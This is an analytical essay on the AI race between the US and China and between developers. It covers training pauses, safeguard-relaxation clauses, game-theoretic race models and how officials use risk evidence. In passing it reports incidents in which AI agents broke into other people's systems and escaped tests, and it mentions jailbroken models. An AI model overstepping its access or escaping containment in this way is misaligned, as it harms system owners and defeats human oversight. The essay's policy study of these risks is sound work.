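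The evaluations probably didn't prompt these restrictions, judging by the dates. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before either the American or the British testing institute existed. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, attributes the November 2026 rules to divisions within the administration.

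Lutnick and Bessent also used opposite findings to defend the same policy. Lutnick argued that Chinese models were so far behind that customers should buy American, while Bessent argued that they were dangerous enough that America had to stay ahead. If a wide gap and a narrow gap both justify competing, the size of the gap probably didn't persuade anyone. This looks like what Weiss calls symbolic use.

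#### What a pause costs

The British figure of a four- to seven-month lead over China allows a rough estimate of how much of that lead developers lose by being cautious. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, which is 12% of a seven-month lead and 21% of a four-month lead. Anthropic's six-week delay to the first stage of training would use up 20% to 35% of the lead.

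These percentages are probably too high, because much of the companies' other work continued during the pauses. They also rest on hacking tests alone, and on release dates, which may not show how far each side has progressed in private. Still, an American developer could apparently pause for a month or two without losing its lead over the best downloadable Chinese models.

That should reassure a government more than a company. OpenAI's closest competitors are other American developers, and its lead over them, if it has one, may be a few weeks. When OpenAI complained that its September pause had hurt its ability to compete, Anthropic and Google were probably a more immediate worry than DeepSeek. An agreement among a few American companies could remove much of the commercial cost of a short pause without Chinese participation.

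### Forecasts of decisive power

The strongest calls to race have been based on forecasts rather than tests. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI could plausibly automate AI research by around 2027. He expected progress to then accelerate until it produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", so he wanted the United States and its allies to develop it before China.

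Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be hard to control and warned that developers were failing to protect their models from theft. He thought these risks made a large lead more valuable, because a country with a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, could slow down at the most hazardous stage without being overtaken.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The government would offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the project would have the highest priority for defence supplies.

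Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In November 2025 President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose is to use AI in scientific research. The administration did adopt the language of racing. Its AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls an American victory imperative.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

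- developers can build AGI soon;
- a country that controls AGI while its competitors do not can dominate them;
- a nation's security therefore depends heavily on who gets AGI;
- another country is racing or is likely to.

A test such as Zero Energy provides some evidence for the first assumption, because it shows AI models doing original security research without help. It provides almost none for the second, because a model that can take over a small, unguarded network would not come close to giving its owner control over other states. It doesn't bear on the fourth. People who call for a race therefore have to base most of their argument on something other than evaluations.

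Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is against a country's own interests. Racing means giving up some safety for speed, which makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its own system. It also gives a rival that expects to be dominated a reason to attack first. If the winner can't control what it has built, then winning is worth very little. (How these incentives work formally is the subject of the next section.)

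Proponents reply that safety researchers may need more capable models to study, and perhaps to use as research assistants, before they can learn to control such models. If so, slowing model development would also slow safety research, and a pause would gain little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the best arguments for speed. The argument is weaker if researchers can still do a lot of safety work on today's models. OpenAI found weaknesses in its own systems during its September pause, using models it already had, which suggests that plenty of this work remains.

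Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about whether a country would use its lead to work on safety. His plan requires a government to race because it believes AGI brings decisive power, then to hold back just as that power comes within reach. The government would have to recognise when to hold back and trust its estimate of how far behind its rival was. It could do this, but the belief that led it to race would also make stopping very hard.

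The critics' weakest claim is that America can influence whether China races. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, and in 2025 they did not think an AGI race had started. Chip restrictions and talk of winning have made it less safe to assume that America has this influence.

### What if a rival ignores the danger?

The frameworks that are supposed to restrain developers also make allowances for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the post introducing the framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if this happens.

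Before relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's release, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has changed the level of risk, and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the rival's "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

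OpenAI argues in its defence that its safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic used much the same reasoning about Fable 5, comparing the jailbroken model with tools already on sale. The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If a free model will explain how to attack a power grid, blocking the explanation in ChatGPT does little to stop attackers and mostly inconveniences legitimate users, such as students.

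However, the condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If a comparable rival refused 50% of forbidden hacking requests, OpenAI could lower its refusal rate from GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% to 55% and still meet the condition. Preventing such a drop would depend on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

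Anthropic's policy defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, and a company that stopped alone might well weaken itself and achieve nothing else. But at most one company can have a significant lead at any time, so if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would pause, and none would in a close contest.

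OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has done something dangerous, which outsiders could in principle check. Safeguard tests such as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek would supply part of the evidence, but a model that complies with 94% of malicious requests matters here only if it is capable enough to count as High. The other clause depends on Anthropic's market position, so Anthropic could continue even if no rival had misbehaved.

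Neither company is publicly known to have used its clause to weaken a particular model's safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such use and appears not to have announced one. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public less than two months after relaxing its policy, and OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 while its competitors continued. The companies used the clauses to keep freedoms they wanted, but so far they have acted more cautiously than their rules require.

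### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the people who compete hardest have also asked for help in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve their successors. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

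Only the first step, which a company can take by itself, has had clear results. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's essay probably contributed to OpenAI's promise in November to give outside evaluators access, but OpenAI also had White House commitments to honour, and after the Hugging Face attack it would have been under pressure to allow some outside access anyway.

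Developers have made much less progress on coordinating their pace. Elon Musk, whose company also develops advanced models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. No group of developers has announced a shared limit on how fast it will train or release models. The White House Accord, which came 17 days after the essay, lets each company set its own pace.

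The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also called for slower development in 2026. It is hard to credit the letter with any particular decision because many other pressures were pushing companies in the same direction that year.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump had said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said of the technology that "we have to watch it". He has objected to giving up American leadership, and a domestic pause would conflict with that objection even more directly than an international agreement would.

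### The US-China dialogue

Trump did agree to talk to China. The first exchange took place in September 2026 alongside trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two delegations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) gives the official Chinese description of the exchange as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without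 a formal AI agreement.

The summer's incidents plausibly contributed. The governments announced the channel for incidents two months after OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems, and such a channel is an obvious response to break-ins by AI agents. But the two presidents were also trying to preserve a trade truce, and a dialogue is easy to agree on at a summit.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two months later neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. The published terms don't make clear whether the Hugging Face attack would have required a call. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worried that without shared criteria one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. That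 risk is the best argument for the channel, because an AI agent that escapes a test in California and breaks into a Chinese ministry would look a lot like American espionage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA reports that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi did publicly call for both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

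The meeting came three days after the new chip restrictions, which China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, also argues that America's lead is the best protection against Chinese models, and he saw no contradiction. The two positions are consistent, since countries can compete to build something and still want to warn each other when it goes wrong. But the dialogue has so far done nothing to slow the competition, and the American side has not tried to use it for that.

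The two governments scheduled the next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this.

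The information that would make such an exchange useful would also make it awkward. An evaluator who explains how to test whether a model can take over a defended network also reveals what the best models can do, and perhaps how to train one to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. The two sides could probably share how they contain a model during a test, log its actions and detect cheating, without revealing how well their models perform.

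## What do models of a race say about risk information?

Whether racing benefits a player depends on what its rival does, and game theory studies such choices. A game-theoretic model lists the players, their options and the value of each combination of choices to each player. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. These models can show whether players who come to believe AI is more dangerous should choose differently, but they can't measure how dangerous it is.

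### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or pause. A developer that races alone wins a prize worth 1. If both make the same choice, each can expect half the prize. If either of them races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe, which replaces the prize and costs each developer 4. All these numbers are invented. Racing alone is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q,

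and the other combinations work out as follows.

| Developer | Rival | q = 5% | q = 15% | q = 15%, prize doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Pauses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Races | Races | 0.275 | −0.175 | 0.25 |
| Pauses | Races | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

At 5%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.275 each, although they would each get 0.5 if both paused.

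Now suppose an evaluator convinces both developers that q is really 15%. Racing alone then yields only 0.25, so a developer whose rival pauses should pause too. But a developer whose rival races should still race, because pausing would give up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are now both equilibria, so the evaluator's information makes a mutual pause possible but is not enough to bring it about.

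Whether a developer should pause then depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause too, and it needs less trust when the danger is greater. At q = 15%, a developer that pauses gains 0.25 if its rival also pauses and loses 0.425 if the rival races, so it should pause only if it thinks the chance of the rival pausing is above 63%. At q = 30%, that threshold falls to 26%.

The evaluator also has to convince both developers, because in this game an alarming result that only one of them sees or believes changes neither's choice. If one believes the risk is 15% and the other still believes it is 5%, the second will race regardless, and the first should race too if it realises this.

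Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in the 15% game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are only weak evidence of what the companies would do.

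#### When the prize grows too

Suppose the finding that raises q to 15% also convinces both developers that the prize is worth 2. Racing alone then yields 1.1, while mutual pausing yields 1.0. The developers are again in a prisoner's dilemma, and they have more to lose from it than before.

In general, with a prize V and a catastrophe that costs C, racing against a pausing rival pays when

q < V / (2(V + C)).

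With C = 4, this limit is 10% for a prize of 1 and about 17% for a prize of 2. A worse catastrophe lowers the limit, to 5% for a prize of 1 if C is 9. Information about danger therefore favours restraint and information about value favours racing, so a report that contains both could favour either. The limit stays below 50% however valuable the prize is, so a credible and high enough estimate of the risk would always make mutual pausing an equilibrium.

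#### Does a second racer add danger?

In the game, catastrophe is equally likely with one racer or two. That assumption might be right if the danger comes from whichever developer first builds a system nobody can control. It seems wrong for accidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which any company running powerful agents could have.

If each racer brings its own independent 15% risk, two racers have a 28% chance of catastrophe. Racing against a racing rival then has an expected payoff of −0.75, compared with −0.6 for pausing, so each developer should pause whatever the other does. This removes the dilemma, whereas the same 15% previously left the developers with a problem of trust. Doubling the prize brings the dilemma back. An evaluator who could tell developers whether the danger comes from the leading project or from every project would therefore help them as much as one who gave them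 a better estimate of q.

### How bad does a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a country would stop developing superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of losing control, which the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both states. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

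If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race otherwise. This is "Trust", the same coordination problem as in the 15% game. Above about 8.9 is "Safe Harmony", where each state should pause even if its rival races, so neither needs to trust the other.

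A fourth outcome, "Subversion", arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the other state does, while the other state should race because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of victory, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology has a larger effect, lowering them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is less sure of winning. An evaluation showing that a particular route to superintelligence works would reduce this uncertainty, so it could encourage racing even if it didn't change estimates of the danger.

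Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If leaders shared that view and believed the 15% probability, then under the model each should pause even if the others don't. They haven't paused, so presumably they believe the probability is much lower, picture a milder catastrophe, or think mainly about the next election. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits domestic politics.

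The model is also less suited to studying risk information than it looks, because a state that takes more risk automatically gets a bigger head start. If an evaluator doubles the estimated risk of racing to 30%, the formulas also increase the head start, and the threshold for pausing alone rises from 8.9 to about 21. If the risk doubles but the head start stays the same, the threshold falls to about 3.1. The second calculation is the right one when an evaluator reports only that racing is more dangerous than people thought.

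"Pausing" is also an odd word for the other option, because a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence without any risk. The option is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to the moratorium in the title, and this makes pausing look better than a real halt might.

Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising in leaders' minds, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government testing institutes since 2023. These are signs of worry, but they don't measure how leaders weigh catastrophe against victory. Official calls for a race to AGI in the same period suggest that the perceived prize was growing too. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters and polling they cite.

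### Knowing who is ahead

A developer can learn where it stands in the race by testing a model's abilities. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) that this knowledge can increase the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates their model of the race.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The teams' enmity, e, is how much they mind a rival winning safely, from 0 (as good as winning themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

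If everyone knows everyone's capability, a team with a lead of Δ chooses

s = Δ / e,

up to the maximum of 1. This is the most safety it can afford without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. The runner-up could win only by going below 0.1, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a 10% chance of its own safe victory the same as a 20% chance of its rival's. So it lets the leader win, with an 80% chance of disaster.

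Suppose two teams with e = 1 have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the average risk of disaster is 83%. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.25 under the same payoffs, and the risk is 75%. The risk is higher with public capabilities because leads are often small, and a leader that knows its lead is small chooses almost no safety. Teams that don't know the capabilities choose a safety level suited to a typical race instead.

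The high percentages come from the model's assumptions, especially that safety always slows teams down and that they choose only once. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is directly relevant to publications such as UK AISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag in hacking. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, also studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Roussel and colleagues cite both models to support their own result that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are level.

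In practice, two governments could read the same test results and each conclude that it was ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability the way one counts missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong. They offer an argument rather than a formal model, but it suggests that bad information about capability is itself dangerous, because governments that both expect to win are more likely to fight.

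Alarming information about risk can have the opposite effect to news of a close race. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the 2016 model, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less, so every team can put more effort into safety. The researchers found that developers gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. If so, a credible warning might help persuade them to sign, although in this version the promise binds only if every competitor does.

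### Can a rival see that a developer has stopped?

Unlike the 2016 model, the two models by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia allow a developer to slow down, watch its rival and then decide what to do next. In these models, letting rivals see each other's progress quickly usually helps.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Pushing the technology further creates the danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. A firm weighs the percentage by which a little more technology would raise its profits, if its rival stood still, against the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the two are equal. In one of the examples, that point is

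(1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀],

where β is how fast the prize grows with better technology, γ is how much being ahead increases a firm's share, λ₀ is the initial hazard and κ is how fast the hazard grows. With illustrative values that Fudenberg and Koh use (β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2), the firms stop by 3.5. If the hazard doubles, they stop by 1.7. If β and γ double as well, the limit goes back to exactly 3.5. A report that doubled both the believed danger and the believed rewards would change nothing here, much as in the simple game.

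Stopping becomes harder if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground, and remains exposed to disaster, until its rival notices and stops too. If noticing takes long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would have stopped with perfect information.

Faster detection does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might be a fanatic who would never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms might stop immediately or might never stop. In this case, initial improvements in monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

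#### Pausing until safety catches up

Two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presented a model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If that firm pauses while ahead, the danger remains until safety research catches up. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together, no faster than safety research.

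A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from a safe starting point:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain pacing;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.

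The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at 0.9 of top speed. A hazard of 0.3 would then rule out a permanent race, whereas at the slower rate it would not be enough to sustain pacing. A firm gives up less by waiting when safety advances faster, so spending on safety research could encourage restraint as much as a more alarming assessment would.

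Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models for a while before deploying them. In the middle range, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival finds out, so pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The longest tolerable delay grows with the danger. With the same α and β, safety at half speed, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard once the firms are ahead of safety, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that delay about seven times as long. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore help pacing survive more secrecy about capabilities.

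This result concerns what rivals know, so private audits such as those in the White House Accord would help only if companies published the findings.

The models reach different conclusions about openness partly because they concern different facts. In the 2016 model, teams learn how close the race is, and a close race leads them to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their rival is keeping to a pause, which lets them keep to it too. A monitoring agreement would ideally reveal whether a company was doing a large training run, but not how good its AI systems were. Revealing the training run would probably also reveal something about the systems' quality, but the two are separable enough that such an agreement is worth trying.

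### Would auditing safety slow anyone down?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the Accord itself in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers three laboratories during a "takeoff" period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the prospects of all three.

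In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint gain would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The laboratories go faster without the rule because each wants to arrive before the others and counts only a third of the industry's added danger when deciding whether to speed up.

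The second reason matters for risk assessments. In Gan's model, a month's delay at racing speed would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A laboratory that discounts the future at 0.25% a month and counts a third of the hazard should accept any one-month delay that reduces the total by more than 0.75 points. Counting only a third of the hazard therefore can't by itself explain why the laboratories refuse to delay, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest between them. On this account, developers could fully understand a risk assessment and still keep racing.

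The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Its audits might still make development safer, but even if every laboratory put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves far less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, however, all three would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Such publication would remove the lead altogether, whereas disclosure in the 2016 model only reveals who is ahead. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of universal, immediate publication. They come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever is published.

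These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose the speed he had assumed, which partly builds in the finding that the contest matters most. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. The share is 65% if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 44% if it carries a 25% chance, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. These problems do not undermine the qualitative point that making each month of development safer does not remove the reward for finishing first.

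### Do people respond to a stated risk?

These models all assume that players work out their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do when told exactly how risky a race is. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

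Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, and the experimenters varied its maximum.

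| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was about 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict Unsafe choices.

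The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that participants were not behaving as their original model predicted. People took more risks in it than in either of the other versions, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the differences were barely statistically significant. But the researchers ran this version months after the others, with a very different mix of nationalities, and the effect of the stated risk was no longer significant once they controlled for such differences. So at most, people distinguished a small risk from a large one.

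The design may explain some of this indifference. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins. Over nine rounds, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback in the 90% version and about a 7% risk in the 60% version. Its expected payoff is 99 points in the 90% version and 103 in the 60% version, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. A participant who noticed this had little reason to care which version they were in.

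The rival's last move mattered more. In the most detailed regression, a player in an average position who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger effect may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than one player reacting to another.

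The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the four main regressions that include race position, only one shows significantly less Unsafe play by people who were ahead (p = 0.048), and that result applies when both players had just played Safe. In the two simplest of the four, the estimate has the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han say these analyses were exploratory and don't establish cause and effect. The experiment provides some evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but little evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

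The participants were not much like officials or company executives. They were 28 years old on average, played anonymously for about 20 minutes, and could earn a bonus of at most £5. They couldn't talk to their rival, sign an agreement or ask an expert. An executive has more time and better advice, but also investors who expect the company to win, so it isn't obvious how an executive's choices would differ from the participants'.

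The danger also differed, because a setback hurt only the winner, whereas the catastrophes in the models hurt everyone. Participants knew the exact probability of a setback and had to pass a comprehension test before playing, but officials who receive an AI risk assessment seldom get a single agreed number.

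## How do officials use risk information?

Social scientists have tested how officials respond to evidence, though mostly on subjects unrelated to AI, such as tax letters, school meals and hostage rescues. The participants included mayors, civil servants and military officers, so these experiments are a better guide to how governments behave than a race game played by anonymous volunteers.

### Does better evidence change policy?

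The clearest sign that research can change policy comes from an experiment in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited about half of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute information session. It covered letters that remind people to pay their taxes and how much these letters had raised payments in randomised trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending such letters. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised that chance by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by roughly 4 points.

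In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores. They could then give up some of their tickets in a prize lottery to see the result of a real trial. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and further if the trial was large, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

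These results are encouraging, but the letters were an easy case because they cost little and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

Evidence seems to matter much less when acting on it means setting up something new. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve their letters and emails. The cities had helped design the trials and received the results, but they later used the tested message in only 27% of cases. They kept 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of the rest, including some that seemed to have made things worse.

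The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had, compared with 6 of 52 (12%) where they had not. The gap was just as wide within a single city. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain it, since 14 of the 15 staff members whose recall the researchers could check remembered the results correctly. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, while a new letter needs staff and a place in someone's routine. City employees said that priority from their leaders would help most, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

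The American response to Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern. Officials restricted the model within about a day through an existing export-control procedure, but took two months to prepare a new voluntary testing scheme. Urgency could explain the difference just as well as habit. Still, an evaluator who wants officials to use a finding should probably work out which existing procedure it fits.

### Do officials notice uncertainty?

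For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid-agency staff. The policymakers were more optimistic than the researchers about how well development programmes would work, and more certain of their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes.

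Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented study results, and then estimated again. The researchers calculated the weight k that each person gave to the new result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate).

If V is the variance of someone's initial belief and W the variance of the new result, an ideal reasoner would set

k = V / (V + W),

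and so would move less for an imprecise result.

The same formula applies to an AI test. Suppose an official expects a model to succeed in 10% of simulated attacks, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the official should raise the estimate to about 20%. If it succeeds in 30 of 100, the estimate should rise to about 28%. An official who ignores precision would raise the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

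Vivalt and Coville found some neglect of precision, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of their three main analyses. People responded more to precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. If that holds for AI, "3 of 10 attempts" is a better way to report a result than "30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%".

Participants took uncertainty into account when they divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers later carried out the choices of one participant, drawn at random. Participants who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. That is sensible for a development programme, which can hold back money until there is better evidence. The same response could be a mistake when a dangerous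 AI model is already on sale, because the danger remains while officials wait for more research.

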